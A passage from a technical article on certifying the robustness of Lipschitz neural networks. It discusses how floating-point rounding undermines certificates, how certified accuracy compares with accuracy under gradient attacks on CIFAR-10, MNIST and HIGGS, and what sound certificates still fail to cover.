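| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

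The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the inputs are long relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the Lipschitz term $L_j\varepsilon$ grows with the radius. The bound on input length is about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 but only 35 times on EMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the average allowance for rounding is slightly larger than the average Lipschitz term. Network size doesn't explain the large loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

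The correction removed no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but removed all of them in 16-bit arithmetic. With 16 bits, $nu$ is 1.5 for a layer with 3,072 inputs, so the error bound is larger than the values it applies to. This method therefore can't certify 16-bit networks, though they may still be robust.

A certificate of this kind is valid only for the arithmetic it assumes. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces very small 32-bit results with zero, which requires slightly larger error terms. The method doesn't yet cover hardware that combines several operations before rounding, and it needs extra terms for residual connections and separate batch normalisation. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

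The same issue arises when training large Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt keeps its weights orthogonal using reduced-precision arithmetic, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Recomputing upper bounds on the layer norms after training checks the constant. Comparing a sample of scores with a 64-bit run would expose a manipulation like the million-unit bias, but it wouldn't bound the error at other inputs.

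### Attacking the model

Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack if both use the same test images, norm and radius. In the CIFAR-10 results of Chiron and colleagues, certified accuracy was higher than accuracy under attack for the network with $L = 1$, but only because the attack's radius was more than three times the certified radius.

At a given radius, the share of robust images lies between the share that is certified and the share that withstands attack. Without an allowance for rounding, Murray's CIFAR-10 network has certificates at radius 0.141 for 46.1% of the test images. Strong gradient attacks at that radius changed the prediction for 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% could be robust images that the bound is too loose to certify, or vulnerable images on which the attacks failed. If we count only the certificates that allow for rounding, the share of robust images is between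 33.0% and 66.6%. On MNIST, Tobler and colleagues found a gap of only 1.72 percentage points between the share certified and the share that withstood attack, so a better certifier could certify few additional images there.

Comparing the results image by image is also important, because overall accuracy under attack can be higher than certified accuracy even when some certificates are false. For example, the 24 false certificates for the modified MNIST network are only 0.24% of the test set.

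The attack also needs checking. Murray recomputed the distance between the two images in exact arithmetic to make sure rounding had not put the adversarial example slightly outside the permitted ball. The attack must run on the deployed version of the network and, if the certificate assumes a valid pixel range, keep pixel values within it. If gradient masking makes the attack fail, the upper figure is too high. If the certificate is loose, an attack can fail even when the radius is inflated, because the radius may be smaller than the true distance to the boundary. A failed attack therefore can't replace the earlier checks.

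### What a sound certificate leaves out

A sound certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Murray's CIFAR-10 network has certificates for 46.1% of the test images, but only 36.0% are both certified and correctly classified, so about 22% of the certified predictions are wrong. For the HIGGS network, 24% of the certified predictions are wrong.

Stability can be undesirable. Suppose a faint spot in a medical image covers four pixels, each 0.1 brighter than its surroundings. Adding the spot changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.2, so a certificate at radius 0.3 guarantees that the network gives the same answer with and without the spot, even if the spot is a sign of disease.

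Other changes leave the correct label alone but are far too large in the chosen norm for the certificate to cover. Moving a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, one pixel to the side switches 40 pixels between black and white. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, or 21 times the MNIST radius of 0.3. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a colour photograph and changes every colour value there by 0.5 gives a distance of about 4.3, or 31 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

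Certifying rotations requires a different argument. *TSS* (2020), a method based on randomized smoothing, divides the range of angles into short intervals and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the image can change within each one. Certificates at a finite set of angles can then cover all the angles in between. Suppose an image changes by at most 5 in Euclidean distance per degree of rotation. If the sampled angles are 0.02 degrees apart, every rotated image is within 0.05 of a sampled one. Certificates with the same prediction and a radius above 0.05 at about 1,000 angles would then cover all rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction. They would not cover a new photograph of the same object, or a rotation combined with a change in lighting.
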